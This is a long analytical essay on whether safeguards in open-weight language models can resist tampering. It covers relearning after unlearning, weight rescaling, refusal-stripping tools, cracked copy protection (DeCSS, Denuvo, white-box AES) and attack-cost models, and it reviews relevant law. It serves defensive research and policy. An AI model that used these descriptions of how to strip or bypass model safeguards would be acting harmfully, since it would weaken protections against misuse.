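Even if the mathematics worked out, a proof probably could not bring the head start down to zero for any model worth publishing. The small model that Rosati and colleagues built to relearn in one step shows why. Its input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and it outputs a·x, where a is its only weight. The weight starts at 0, so the output is always 0 and gives no information about the answer. One training step of size 1 changes a to 1, which makes the model perfect. One step is enough because the useful feature, x, was there from the start.

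Pretraining supplies many such features. In another of their experiments, BERT-Tiny, a very small language model with ordinary pretraining, learned a task it had never trained on in about 75 steps. The same network with random weights hadn't learned it after 1,000 steps. A third version, which had learned the task and then gone through unlearning, took about 250 steps, longer than the pretrained model that had never trained on the task. But in the one run where they tried it, rescaling some of the weights without changing the model's outputs cut the time from 280 steps to 25. The model was tiny and the runs were few, but the gap between 75 steps and more than 1,000 is large, and filtering the data would not close it.

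For a real model, the features include English, arithmetic, ordinary chemistry, and the ability to follow a procedure and spot a mistake in it, all of which it can learn from safe documents.

The developer can't remove these features without hurting honest users. Suppose a vaccine maker wants a model that can troubleshoot growing a harmless virus in cells. Fine-tuning the released weights to do this costs $2,000, and getting such a model without any released weights would cost $300,000. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus needs most of the same skill, so they save most of that $298,000 too. If the developer could prove that the weights saved an attacker nothing on cell culture, the vaccine maker would save nothing either, because fine-tuning works the same way for both.

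The conflict is sharpest for hacking, where the harmful and useful skills are nearly the same. But a model can be excellent at contract law and, apart from its command of English, give almost no advantage to somebody growing viruses. Biology is somewhere in between. The closer a model's lawful uses are to the dangerous subject, the larger the head start it has to give someone trying to misuse it.

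If a model is better than anything else people can download, the qualities that make it worth releasing also give attackers a head start.

A developer could try for a weaker guarantee, that its model is no better a starting point for learning the harmful skill than a general model that was never trained on the subject. This looks more plausible, and the lock built with iO would already achieve something similar against an attacker without the key. But the guarantee would help only as much as the general model is hard to teach, and models trained on filtered data have so far been very easy to teach, with as little as 16 papers' worth of text in the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi.

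### Could a developer leave the model in a trap?

Some hardness results are about training rather than the functions themselves. Finding good weights for a network of a given shape can be intractable even when they exist. Klivans and Sherstov recall that learning an intersection of halfspaces is NP-hard if the learner's answer must also be an intersection of halfspaces. NP-hard means that a fast method would also solve a huge class of problems for which no fast method is known. So perhaps a developer could publish weights from which a good solution for the harmful task is practically impossible to find.

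The hardness depends on restricting the form of the answer. Kearns and Valiant give the example of rules with two alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". Finding a rule of this form that fits the examples is NP-hard, but a learner who may write the answer in another form can learn efficiently. An attacker with the weights can add layers or widen the network. They do not need the best weights for the original shape, only a model that passes the harm threshold.

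A trap that stops one kind of training can also be very easy to escape. Rosati and colleagues describe a model that outputs a·b·x, where the correct answer is again x. If the developer sets both a and b to zero, the slope of the loss is zero for each, so gradient descent never changes them. If the developer sets only a to zero and leaves b at 1, the output is the same, but one step of gradient descent fixes it. An attacker can escape the trap by adding a small random number to each weight, after which training will almost always work.

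Larger traps are harder to build. In the SpecDef paper, Rosati and colleagues reject bad valleys as a defence partly because finding one, if one exists at all, is computationally intractable. The developer has to solve that hard problem, finding a valley that is bad for virology and good for everything else, while the attacker only has to get out of it. These results are about typical or worst-case networks, so they don't rule out a deliberately designed trap. But even with a designed trap, the attacker could start again from other weights.

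### Attempts so far

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no scheme that bases tamper resistance on the hardness of learning. Someone may have proposed one elsewhere, but if so, it has had little influence on the papers likely to cite it. A few proposals have some features of such a scheme but lack others.

The obfuscation design by Cheng and colleagues relies on a hardness assumption, but it protects a capability already in the model and doesn't make public documents harder to learn from. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) takes its definition of unlearning from cryptography. Roughly, unlearning succeeds if nobody can tell the result from a model trained without the forgotten data. The paper proves that no deterministic procedure can meet this standard for a broad class of training methods, though a randomised one might. Even complete success would only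 produce the equivalent of a filtered model, whose general abilities would give an attacker the same head start in learning the harmful skill.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to quantify how long a model takes to relearn a forgotten subject, but its bounds assume that the attacker uses gradient descent and that the loss is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. Large networks don't have a loss like that, and attackers don't have to use gradient descent. The evidence for Sakamoto and colleagues' training lock is experimental. At moderate learning rates, their locked model learned more slowly than an unlocked one and levelled off at a higher loss. At the highest rate they tried, the locked model broke down.

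*Gradient Immunity* (2026) freezes or encrypts a small part of the network that matters for safety and leaves the rest open for users to train. Its threat model excludes anyone who deletes, replaces or separately retrains the protected part. The paper argues that such attacks take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, and that an attacker with much greater resources could train a separate harmful model anyway. That is reasonable for a defence against ordinary fine-tuning. A hardness proof would have to cover the excluded attackers, and show that replacing the protected part takes about as many resources as building the capability from scratch.

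## What do copy protection and tamper-resistant hardware show?

For decades, film studios, game publishers and banks have handed protected products to millions of people, some of whom want to break the protection and can work on it at home for as long as they like. A developer who publishes weights is in much the same position. None of these companies could prove that their protections would hold, so the best evidence of the protections' strength is how long they lasted.

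### How DVD encryption failed

According to the federal court decision in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (New York, 2000), film studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996 to encrypt films on DVD, and began selling discs in early 1997. Only licensed players held the keys, and the licences forbade equipment that could copy the films. In late September 1999, Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two online acquaintances reverse-engineered a licensed player and worked out the algorithm and its keys. They wrote DeCSS, a program that turns a protected disc into an ordinary file of almost identical quality. The court barred a hacker magazine from posting the program or linking to it, but by then hundreds of other sites claimed to offer it.

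Each DVD carried about 400 copies of its own key, each encrypted with a different player's key, so anyone who learned a single player's key could decrypt every film. The cipher was also weak, with a 40-bit key that has only about 1.1 trillion possible values. Stevenson (1999) showed in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* that people could have copied the films even if every player had kept its keys safe in hardware.

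The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999) that a stronger cipher would not have saved DVD encryption, because a computer has to decrypt a film before it can show it. The film and the key are then both in the memory of a machine the attacker controls. Manufacturers were supposed to disguise the decryption software, but Schneier thought such disguises delayed hackers by only a couple of weeks.

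CSS was a weak scheme but lasted about two and a half years. Biddle, England and colleagues observe in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* that it fell very soon after better compression, bigger disks and faster connections made films practical to share. Before that, few people had much reason to break it. A safeguard on a model that nobody particularly wants to misuse could look durable for the same reason.

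### Break once, break everywhere

Biddle and his co-authors, who were engineers at Microsoft, wrote their paper in 2002. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people pass copies around, from file-sharing networks to discs swapped between friends. They assumed that some users of any widely distributed item will be able to copy it, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link those people. It follows that any popular item eventually leaks, because a few experts get past its protection and everybody else copies from them. They reported that every software copy-protection system deployed by then had been broken. They excluded military and industrial secrets from their argument because few people ever hold copies of those.

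Copy protection is weaker when a method that breaks one customer's copy works on everyone else's, as happened with DVDs. Satellite broadcasters limit the damage by changing their keys every few seconds, so a stolen key soon stops working. Published weights are highly exposed to this problem because everyone downloads the same file. An attack that works on one copy works on all of them, and one person can share an altered copy with everyone else.

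How well copy protection works depends on how easily people can share copies. Biddle and colleagues argue that even a sophisticated protection would be useless if copies reached every interested person instantly, while even a weak one would work very well if people shared only within small, isolated groups. Most real cases fall in between. Models are probably close to the first extreme for anyone who can search the web, although the largest ones are too big for most people to run.

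The studios still did very well from DVDs. By the court's account, more than five million American households owned players in 2000, and discs brought in a substantial share of the studios' home-video revenue. According to Biddle and colleagues, this is because most customers will pay for a product that is cheap and convenient enough, even when a free copy exists.

### What a few weeks are worth

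Games show most clearly what temporary protection can achieve. The Austrian company Denuvo sells software that game publishers add to their programs to stop people from altering them. In 2024 William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, published a study of 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers seldom release sales figures, so he estimated sales from user reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

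WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) summarises research which found that a game cracked in its first week earns about 20% less than it would have if the protection had held. The loss is about 5% if the crack comes six weeks after release, and close to zero if it comes in week twelve.

Most of a game's sales come soon after release, so the publisher doesn't need copy protection to last. For a game that would otherwise earn $10 million, a crack in the first week costs $2 million and a crack in week six costs $500,000. Protection that lasts six weeks saves $1.5 million, three-quarters of what perfect protection would save. heise's *Games* reports that Volckmann sees little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, especially since it can cause technical problems and many players dislike it.

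The study compares protected games with other protected games, so it doesn't show what a publisher gains by using Denuvo. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked sooner. This makes it less likely that crackers distorted the comparison by choosing the best games first, and more likely that the crack itself caused the loss.

A publisher also can't know how many weeks the protection will last. The table follows the history in Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*.

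| Period | How well Denuvo held |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Crackers took about a month |
| 2016 | A new version held for about a year and a half |
| 2017 | Cracks on release day became normal |
| 2018 | Another layer of disguise meant weeks or months of work per game |
| 2019 | Crackers broke it fully again |
| 2020–2025 | Most games stayed uncracked |
| Early 2026 | Some games fell on release day, one within an hour |

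During the quiet period that began in 2020, apparently only two people were seriously working on cracking Denuvo. The protection held partly because very few people had the skill and patience to do the job and were willing to do it unpaid. That period ended in December 2025, when a group calling itself MKDev published a different kind of attack. It runs a layer of software underneath Windows that intercepts Denuvo's checks, rather than removing them from the game. Users have to switch off many of Windows' security features to use it, but enough of them were willing to. Denuvo's record over the previous five years was a very poor guide to how long it would last.

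Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, reports that Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker over 26 games in September 2026, apparently its first such case in the United States. Later that month, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026), a group known for the new attack reportedly shut down after a member cited the legal risk. Deterring one cracker helps when so few people can break a protection. But a company can sue crackers because publishing their work makes them visible. It would have no such way to notice a person who retrains a model at home and keeps the result.

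### Hiding a key in code the attacker can read

White-box cryptography addresses a purer version of this problem. It tries to hide a key inside a program from an attacker who has the program and can run it, pause it and read every number in memory. Ordinary encryption is designed to resist an attacker who sees only the program's inputs and outputs. Goubin, Paillier and Rivain (2019), in *How to reveal the secrets of an obscure white-box implementation*, note that companies use white-box cryptography widely in copy protection and mobile payments.

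An attacker who can read the program's memory can find the 128-bit key of AES, the standard cipher, one piece at a time. They guess eight bits, work out what some intermediate number would be if the guess were right, and check whether the program produces it. The key has 16 such pieces with 256 possibilities each, so 4,096 tests replace the 2^128 needed to guess all 128 bits together from outside. Designers respond by mixing random values into the intermediate numbers, and attackers look for ways to cancel the mixing out.

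According to Mercadier and colleagues, practical attacks, many of them fully automated, have broken every white-box design that academics have published. In the WhibOx contest, designers submit programs that contain a key, anonymously if they like, and anyone may try to extract it. In 2017, attackers broke all 94 submitted programs, which contained AES keys. They broke 86% in less than a day, and the winning program lasted 28 days.

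Some entries survived the next contest, which ran for five months in 2019, but researchers later broke its three winning designs. In 2021 the organisers switched from AES to digital signatures, and attackers broke all 97 entries, according to the security company Ledger. The organisers award points for how long a design lasts, which suggests they expect designs to be broken eventually.

The designers' task was about as easy as such tasks get, because they had to hide only a 16-byte key and could make the surrounding code as confusing as they liked. Companies still use the technique, presumably because a payment app can fetch a new key, which limits how long a stolen one works. Nobody can put a time limit on weights that people have already downloaded. The stronger forms of obfuscation that come with security proofs are still far too slow to use on a model.

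### Secrets with a wall around them

Hardware does better because it can put a physical barrier between the attacker and the secret. Banks keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in sealed modules whose circuits sit inside a mesh of fine wires. If somebody drills through the mesh, the module detects the damage and erases the keys, so the attacker can't recover them.

Hardware that erases its secrets when attacked makes each failed attempt expensive. Suppose an attack on a $20,000 module works one time in ten and destroys the module whenever it fails. The attacker would need about ten modules on average, at a total of $200,000. A failed attack on published weights costs only the computing, because the attacker still has the original file.

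Buyers can also find out how much effort a device should withstand. The American standard FIPS 140 sorts cryptographic modules into four levels. Roughly, a level 2 module must show visible signs of tampering, a level 3 module must erase its keys when somebody opens a cover, and a level 4 module must detect an intrusion from any direction. Common Criteria, an international scheme, comes closer to measuring the attack cost C. Its evaluators attack the product and score the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that a successful attack needs. A product earns a high rating if only very demanding attacks succeed.

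A similar rating for a model would go out of date faster, because someone using a new attack may need only a download, rather than a physical chip and the equipment to attack it.

Some hardware is weaker than a sealed module. In 1999 Schneier called tamperproof hardware largely a myth and expected people to overcome it eventually. Many ordinary processors, including versions sold by Intel, AMD and Arm, now contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents are supposed to stay hidden even from the machine's owner. Mercadier and colleagues call the security of these environments uncertain because the chips are so complicated that researchers keep finding side channels, clues such as timing or power use that reveal what a chip is doing.

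Their own design, OBSCURE, puts as little as possible in secure hardware, because a simpler chip is much easier to protect. The program runs on the user's computer, but every value it handles is encrypted. For each short group of instructions, the computer sends the encrypted values to a small secure chip, which decrypts them, does the arithmetic and sends back an encrypted result. Each value also carries a label for the run it belongs to, so the user can't learn anything by mixing values from different runs or swapping instructions around. The largest version of the chip needs less than 1.3 kilobytes of working memory, apart from its encryption circuits, while one earlier secure processor needed more than 512 kilobytes.

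One of the demonstrations hid the weights of a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A language model would run much more slowly, since all its arithmetic would have to pass through the chip. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations per token. If the chip could do 10 million a second, each token would take more than 20 minutes.

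### Models that run only on approved chips

For a large model, the protected area would have to be on the processors that run it. The developer would publish encrypted weights, and a processor would receive the key only after proving that it was genuine and running the developer's unmodified software. Nvidia has offered a protected mode of this general kind since its H100 chip. Even at one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100s, so the design would also have to protect the data passing between them.

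If the processor got the decryption key only when running approved software, a developer would regain some of the control lost by publishing weights. That software would include the filters that a weight holder can otherwise leave out. The developer could also allow fine-tuning inside the protected area and check the training data first.

If the weights ran only on approved machines, an attacker would need to extract them from just one machine, once. The attacker could pick the worst-protected machine, as Johansen's group in effect did when it got in through a single player. The machine's owner also has physical access to it and can attach probes. Once extracted, the decrypted weights are an ordinary file that anybody can copy and retrain.

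The developer could make a leak easier to trace by giving each customer slightly different weights. Biddle and colleagues considered this for films and warned that someone with several marked copies can often damage the marks by averaging the copies. Weights are easy to average, so the marks would have to be designed to survive it. The method also needs a list of customers, which doesn't exist for a public download.

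A cheaper idea is to have the model check which machine it is running on. Software companies have long tied programs to a particular computer, or to a plug-in device called a dongle. Biddle and colleagues say this works only if nobody can fake the machine's identity and nobody can edit out the check. Unencrypted weights don't meet the second condition, because whoever holds them can run them with their own software and ignore everything else that came with them.

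Hardware protection is strong only when the weights are encrypted, and a model released that way is no longer open-weight. Anyone may be able to download the file, but only someone with an approved machine and the developer's permission can run it. Researchers couldn't examine the weights, and users could change them only in the ways the developer allowed. The model would be closer to a hosted one running in the customer's building. That could be very useful to a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere, but it would do little for a university group that wants to study how the model works or a small company with ordinary chips.

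### How far the comparison goes

Schneier's argument about DVDs applies to any capability that the developer leaves in the weights for some people to use. If the model computes the answer on the attacker's machine, the attacker can watch it do so. The argument applies less neatly to refusal training, where the model is not supposed to give the harmful answer to anyone. The attacker has no authorised output to copy and must switch the capability back on, which the experiments with unlearning and refusal training have shown is usually easy.

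The argument does not apply to filtered pretraining. A film has to be on the disc because it is what the customer paid for. A model can be useful without information on how to make a particular poison, so its developer can leave that information out of the training data and still have a product. The long record of failed copy protection is therefore weak evidence against filtering, but much stronger evidence against locks, passwords and hidden checks, which all depend on keeping something secret inside a file that the attacker owns.

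But a weight holder can restore a missing capability, while a pirate can't reconstruct a missing film by watching others. A filtered model can learn the missing biology from published papers, and in some experiments it needed very few of them. Casper and colleagues also raise the possibility that dangerous capabilities could emerge from harmless data that passed through a filter. A pirate also wants a particular film, whereas a poisoner will take any model that gives good enough advice, including one from another developer. The rebuild cost R therefore matters here in a way it never did for copy protection.

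Copy protection and model safeguards also have different standards for success. A film studio can do well if most people pay, even if a minority use a break, and DVDs made money despite DeCSS. A game publisher can absorb the loss of a fifth of a game's revenue. Fraud is somewhat similar, since a safeguard that stops nine in ten would-be scammers probably prevents a good deal of harm. But for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a safeguard that stops nine in ten attackers may still be inadequate, because one success could be enough to cause that harm.

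## How much durability would be worth having?

No safeguard in published weights holds against everyone for ever, so a developer has to decide whom it should stop and for how long. A safeguard does its job against an attacker with budget B if

C_t > B at every date t while people still need the protection

where C_t, as before, is the price of the cheapest known attack at date t. How long the need lasts depends on what other people do with the time. A strong hacking model may need protection for some months, while software companies fix their flaws, and a biology model for the years it takes to develop vaccines and better detection. With a poison recipe, a safeguard that wears off only postpones the harm.

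### What three years would cost

Casper and colleagues doubt that resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps is a meaningful barrier, since those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 10,000-step attack by O'Brien and colleagues took 34 chip-hours, which is about $100 at $3 an hour and $200 at $6. Using the $200 figure favours the defence, both because it assumes the higher price and because a cheaper attack exists. Fine-tuning the same model for 126 steps on quiz questions later took it past 60% on the biology test, and would cost about seven cents at the same rate.

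Suppose the developer wants to keep out somebody with $10,000 for three years. If the price of an attack falls by a factor f every year, then over T years it has to start at

C_0 = B × f^T

With the older figures for the fall in training costs, f is 1.4 if only hardware improves and 4.2 if software improves too. Over three years, the slow rate divides the price by 2.7, so the attack has to cost about $27,000 on the day of release. The fast rate divides it by 74, so the attack has to cost about $740,000. The $200 attack would have to cost 137 times as much in the first case and 3,700 times as much in the second.

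By the same formula, a safeguard would last ln(C_0 ÷ B) ÷ ln f years. One that costs $100,000 to break today would hold off the attacker with $10,000 for 6.8 years at the slow rate and 1.6 years at the fast one.

No safeguard on a small model could meet the higher target, because an attacker who faced a $740,000 safeguard would train the model again instead. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-weight model in about 15,000 chip-hours, which would cost $46,000 to $92,000 at the same two rents. At the fast rate, retraining would cost less than $10,000 after 1.1 to 1.5 years, and from then on even a perfect safeguard would be worth nothing against this attacker.

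Newer estimates of software progress make the target even harder to reach. Combining the best guess from Epoch AI's survey with its latest hardware figure gives a 14.9-fold fall in costs each year. At that rate, three years of protection would need a safeguard that costs $33 million to break, more than three times the estimated cost of training Evo 2.

### How fast the price would have to grow with model size

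The models that worry people are much larger than 7 billion weights, and attacks on them cost more. A simple way to describe this is a power law,

C = C_ref × (N ÷ N_ref)^k

where C_ref is the attack cost for a model with N_ref weights, and N is the size of the larger model. The exponent k is the unknown. With k = 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to attack, and with k = 2 it costs a hundred times as much.

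The table gives the k that would keep out the attacker with $10,000 for three years, starting from three possible attack costs at 7 billion weights.

| Attack cost at 7 billion weights | 70 billion, slow rate | 70 billion, fast rate | 700 billion, slow rate | 700 billion, fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

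For a model with 70 billion weights, each tenfold cut in the starting cost adds 1 to the exponent. For the seven-cent attack, k would have to be 5.6 even at the slow rate.

The compute needed per token is proportional to the number of weights, so k = 1 means that the attacker needs the same amount of text at every model size. Developers usually train larger models on proportionally more text, so k = 2 means that the attack stays a fixed share of pretraining. k can't stay above 2 as models grow, because the attack would eventually cost more than training the model again. At 70 billion weights, the $740,000 target would be roughly a third to two-thirds of the retraining cost, if the developer used the usual 20 tokens per weight. By comparison, the attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 0.06% of pretraining.

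We can estimate k from the token counts in Glarou and Jaggi. As models grew from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, which gives a k of about 0.9. For filtering with suppression during pretraining, the amount rose more than fivefold, which gives a k of about 1.8.

The second figure is encouraging, but the trend starts from a very low cost. At the price per token of the $200 attack, undoing the filtering on the largest of these models costs about one cent, and undoing the suppression costs 20 cents. If both trends continued, attacking a 70-billion-weight model would cost 40 cents if it were protected by filtering alone and about $340 if it were protected by suppression. At 700 billion weights, the figures would be $3 and about $20,000.

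So suppression might come close to the $27,000 target on a very large model. That estimate extrapolates the trend to a model almost 700 times larger than any they tested, and they pretrained each model only once. They also found that past a certain strength, more suppression reduces the model's general ability and adds hardly any resistance, although larger models reach that point later. None of their attackers used the weight rescaling from the October tests by Rosati and colleagues. But nobody has yet combined suppression with token filtering, and the combination might work better than either alone.

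### When computing isn't the main expense

The calculation so far counts only the cost of computing, which is probably the least important cost in most attacks. If an attack takes $200 of computing, $10,000 of specialised text and $15,000 of an expert's time, it costs $25,200, and the person with $10,000 can't afford it. The safeguard already works in that case, and cheaper chips would make almost no difference because computing is under 1% of the total.

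But obstacles of this kind can disappear suddenly, as in the earlier timeline, and that could happen in the first month or not for ten years. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck access to training data can be. The experiments with public papers don't resolve this, because the attackers in them easily found text. A developer who relies on scarce data therefore needs a reason to think the data will stay scarce.

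The fast rate may also overstate how quickly computing for an attack gets cheaper. Much of the progress in software comes from better network designs and training recipes, which help people who build new models, but an attacker is stuck with the released model's design. The price of the attack probably falls at closer to the hardware rate most of the time and drops sharply whenever somebody finds a better method. The rebuild cost R does fall at the fast rate, however, and C can't stay above R.

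Sharing matters more than either of these, because one person can break the safeguard and publish the result for everyone else. A developer who wants to keep a model from people with $10,000 therefore has to plan for the budget of the richest person willing to do that. If that person has $1 million, the three-year target becomes $2.7 million at the slow rate and $74 million at the fast one.

### What each level of durability buys

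In the SpecDef paper, Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which nobody is trying to break the model, from a "security regime", in which motivated attackers have varying skill and budgets. They argue that slowing down training is useful in the safety regime, but that attackers in the security regime can undo the slowdown.

Accidental damage to safeguards belongs to the safety regime. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own invoices doesn't want to remove any safeguard, so the safeguard only has to survive the training honest users do, regardless of what it would cost an attacker to remove. Refusal training often doesn't survive it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to evidence that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. Filtering holds up better, since the models filtered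 by O'Brien and colleagues learned no hazardous biology from Wikipedia articles, but it only keeps the filtered knowledge from coming back. SpecDef can prevent the accident by making the model untrainable, but then the firm can't fine-tune it either.

Everyone else falls under the security regime. The table shows what an attack would have to cost on release day to keep out attackers with various budgets. The budgets are illustrative, and each range runs from the slow rate to the fast one.

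| Attacker | Budget | To hold for one year | To hold for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | $100 | $140 to $420 | $270 to $7,400 |
| Individual without special skills | $10,000 | $14,000 to $42,000 | $27,000 to $740,000 |
| Funded group | $1 million | $1.4 million to $4.2 million | $2.7 million to $74 million |
| State | $1 billion | $1.4 billion to $4.2 billion | $2.7 billion to $74 billion |

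**Casual users** will download an altered model or run a free tool, but won't collect data or set up a training run. Refusal training does little against them, since the tool removes refusals in minutes, and Transformer reports that hundreds of gpt-oss versions without refusals have appeared since its release. Missing knowledge is a better obstacle, because removing refusals doesn't teach the model anything. In Rathi and Radford's tests, a token-filtered model answered a health question by explaining that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

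Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, and it didn't start refusing ordinary questions. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training. A casual user can still paste a manual into the prompt, or wait for somebody else to upload a copy retrained on the missing material.

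**Individuals with some money.** A person with $10,000 can easily afford the computing. The main obstacle for most of them at present is not knowing how to assemble the data, choose the settings and judge the result. A safeguard that adds a few days of expert work may therefore be more useful here than one that adds a few thousand training steps, at least until AI agents can do that work reliably.

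**Funded groups.** A developer can hope to delay a group with $1 million. If the safeguard costs $3 million to break on release, the group has to wait about 3.3 years at the slow rate or nine months at the fast one. Few models could have such a safeguard, because retraining the model from scratch and every other route to the capability must also cost more than $3 million.

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a government with $1 billion can train its own, and the ceiling R is already below its budget.

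### Alternatives and the rest of the attack

A safeguard protects nothing once people can download an equally capable model without one. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Sophie notes in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* that Chinese companies still publish their models' weights, although Meta, long the strongest advocate of open release, recently kept its most capable model proprietary.

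If an equally capable unprotected model is released after six months, the developer needs only six months of durability. Keeping out an attacker with $10,000 for that long means making an attack cost between $12,000 and $20,000, far below the $740,000 that three years might require. The three-year target therefore has to apply to all the developers near the front, because if only one met it, its last two and a half years of protection would be useless.

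The value of a safeguard also depends on what else the attacker must pay for. Let L be the cost of everything apart from the model, such as a laboratory, materials and staff. An attacker needs at least L + C, so the safeguard keeps out only people who can pay L but not L + C. If L is $200,000 and C is $27,000, those are people with between $200,000 and $227,000. For an online scam, L is close to zero, so the same safeguard keeps out everybody with less than $27,000, which is probably most of the people who would try.

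This makes safeguards on biology models look nearly pointless, but it leaves out the model's help in the laboratory. Suppose good troubleshooting advice cuts L from $500,000 to $200,000. The attacker saves $300,000, so unlocking the model is worthwhile at any cost up to that amount. A safeguard that cost more than that to break would keep the original barrier in place, while one that cost less would only reduce the saving.

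The other option is to raise L directly. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* recommends starting with physical steps, such as DNA synthesis and obtaining specialised equipment and controlled materials, because controls there plausibly depend much less on whether models are open or how robust their safeguards are. Adding $27,000 to the cost of materials keeps out the same people as adding $27,000 to the cost of tampering, and it works whichever model they use. Higher material costs do nothing against fraud or hacking, which involve few physical steps to control.

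### Budgets written into law

Lawmakers have also had to choose a budget, in their case for how much someone can change a model before becoming responsible for it in place of the original developer.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety protocols. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to the National Law Review. A fine-tuned model would have counted as a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill priced computing at the average market rate for cloud services, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

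Under the bill, a copy modified for less than $10 million still counted as a derivative of the original, and the developer's duties extended to derivatives. In effect, the bill would have made a developer responsible for what other people could do to its model for less than that amount, which is 50,000 times the price of the 10,000-step attack. No published safeguard comes close to withstanding an attack with that budget, so a developer of open weights would have had to rely mainly on showing that the model couldn't cause great harm even after tampering. After 2027, the limit would have changed only with inflation, so it would have covered more tampering as computing got cheaper.

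Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

The European Union's rule uses a share of computing instead of a sum of money. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) says that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification substantially changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

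The Commission chose a relative threshold because a given amount of extra training takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed one would have been harder on people who modify large models. It also reasoned that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification would change the risk. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

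Tampering takes far less computing than the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered model with about 1/600 of the threshold amount, and stripping out refusals takes much less. Someone who removes a safeguard with so little computing and uploads the result wouldn't become a provider under the computing test. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change had significantly altered the systemic risk. A person who tampers with a model at home to commit a crime is unlikely to file the paperwork even if they count as a provider.

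The guidelines also limit what a provider can gain from a strong safeguard. A provider can argue that a model above the computing threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds for this. The provider may count them only as measures to reduce the risk.

Unlike the Californian limits, the European one is in use. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* states that it isn't legally binding but will guide enforcement. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, but providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

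## Should researchers keep working on tamper resistance?

Nobody has yet demonstrated a safeguard that would last three years against a person with $10,000 who wants to misuse a capable open-weight model. Researchers who accept this disagree about whether to improve the safeguards, replace them with hardware and cryptography, or put the effort into measures outside the model.

### The case for carrying on

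Casper and colleagues make the most detailed case for continuing this research. They list 16 open problems, several of which reflect how little developers have tried so far. Past defences trained against simulated attacks each covered only a narrow class of attacks. Developers could use a wider mix, train the defence for much longer, or begin during pretraining. They could also study how models that never learned a subject differ internally from models that merely hide their knowledge of it, and then train models to resemble the first kind.

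Some evidence favours building in resistance early. In experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the largest model needed about 20 times as much text to relearn a subject when suppression ran throughout pretraining as it did after document filtering alone. Training a model against more attacks looks less promising, because an attacker can always use one that the training didn't include.

Supporters of the research acknowledge its poor record. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the same list of problems, Casper says it is "hard to overstate just how limited the progress" on defences added after pretraining has been. He still expects advances soon, because he thinks plenty of fairly easy work remains undone.

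Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in Transformer that it is "far too early to dismiss" tamper-resistant designs and unlearning. They want companies that publish weights to invest as seriously in safeguards as in releases. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues describe such safeguards as early-stage but offer TAR as a promising example. TAR is weak support for their case, because independent testers broke it with small changes to the training settings.

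Filtered pretraining is a better reason to keep working on tamper resistance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits it with more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, but adds that nobody knows which capabilities filtering works for or how to do it well at scale. The gain came from removing material before the model could learn from it, which few teams had tried because it means training a model from scratch. The many failures of safeguards added after training are therefore weaker evidence against methods that act earlier. Trying such methods isn't expensive either, since training one of the filtered models with 6.9 billion weights would cost less than $100,000 at the rental prices used earlier.

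### Hardware and cryptography instead

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion from their proof that attackers can easily undo a broad class of defences that slow training. They say high training costs deter only people with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wanted a weapon. For guarantees against such attackers, they suggest hardware attestation, functional encryption and model compilation.

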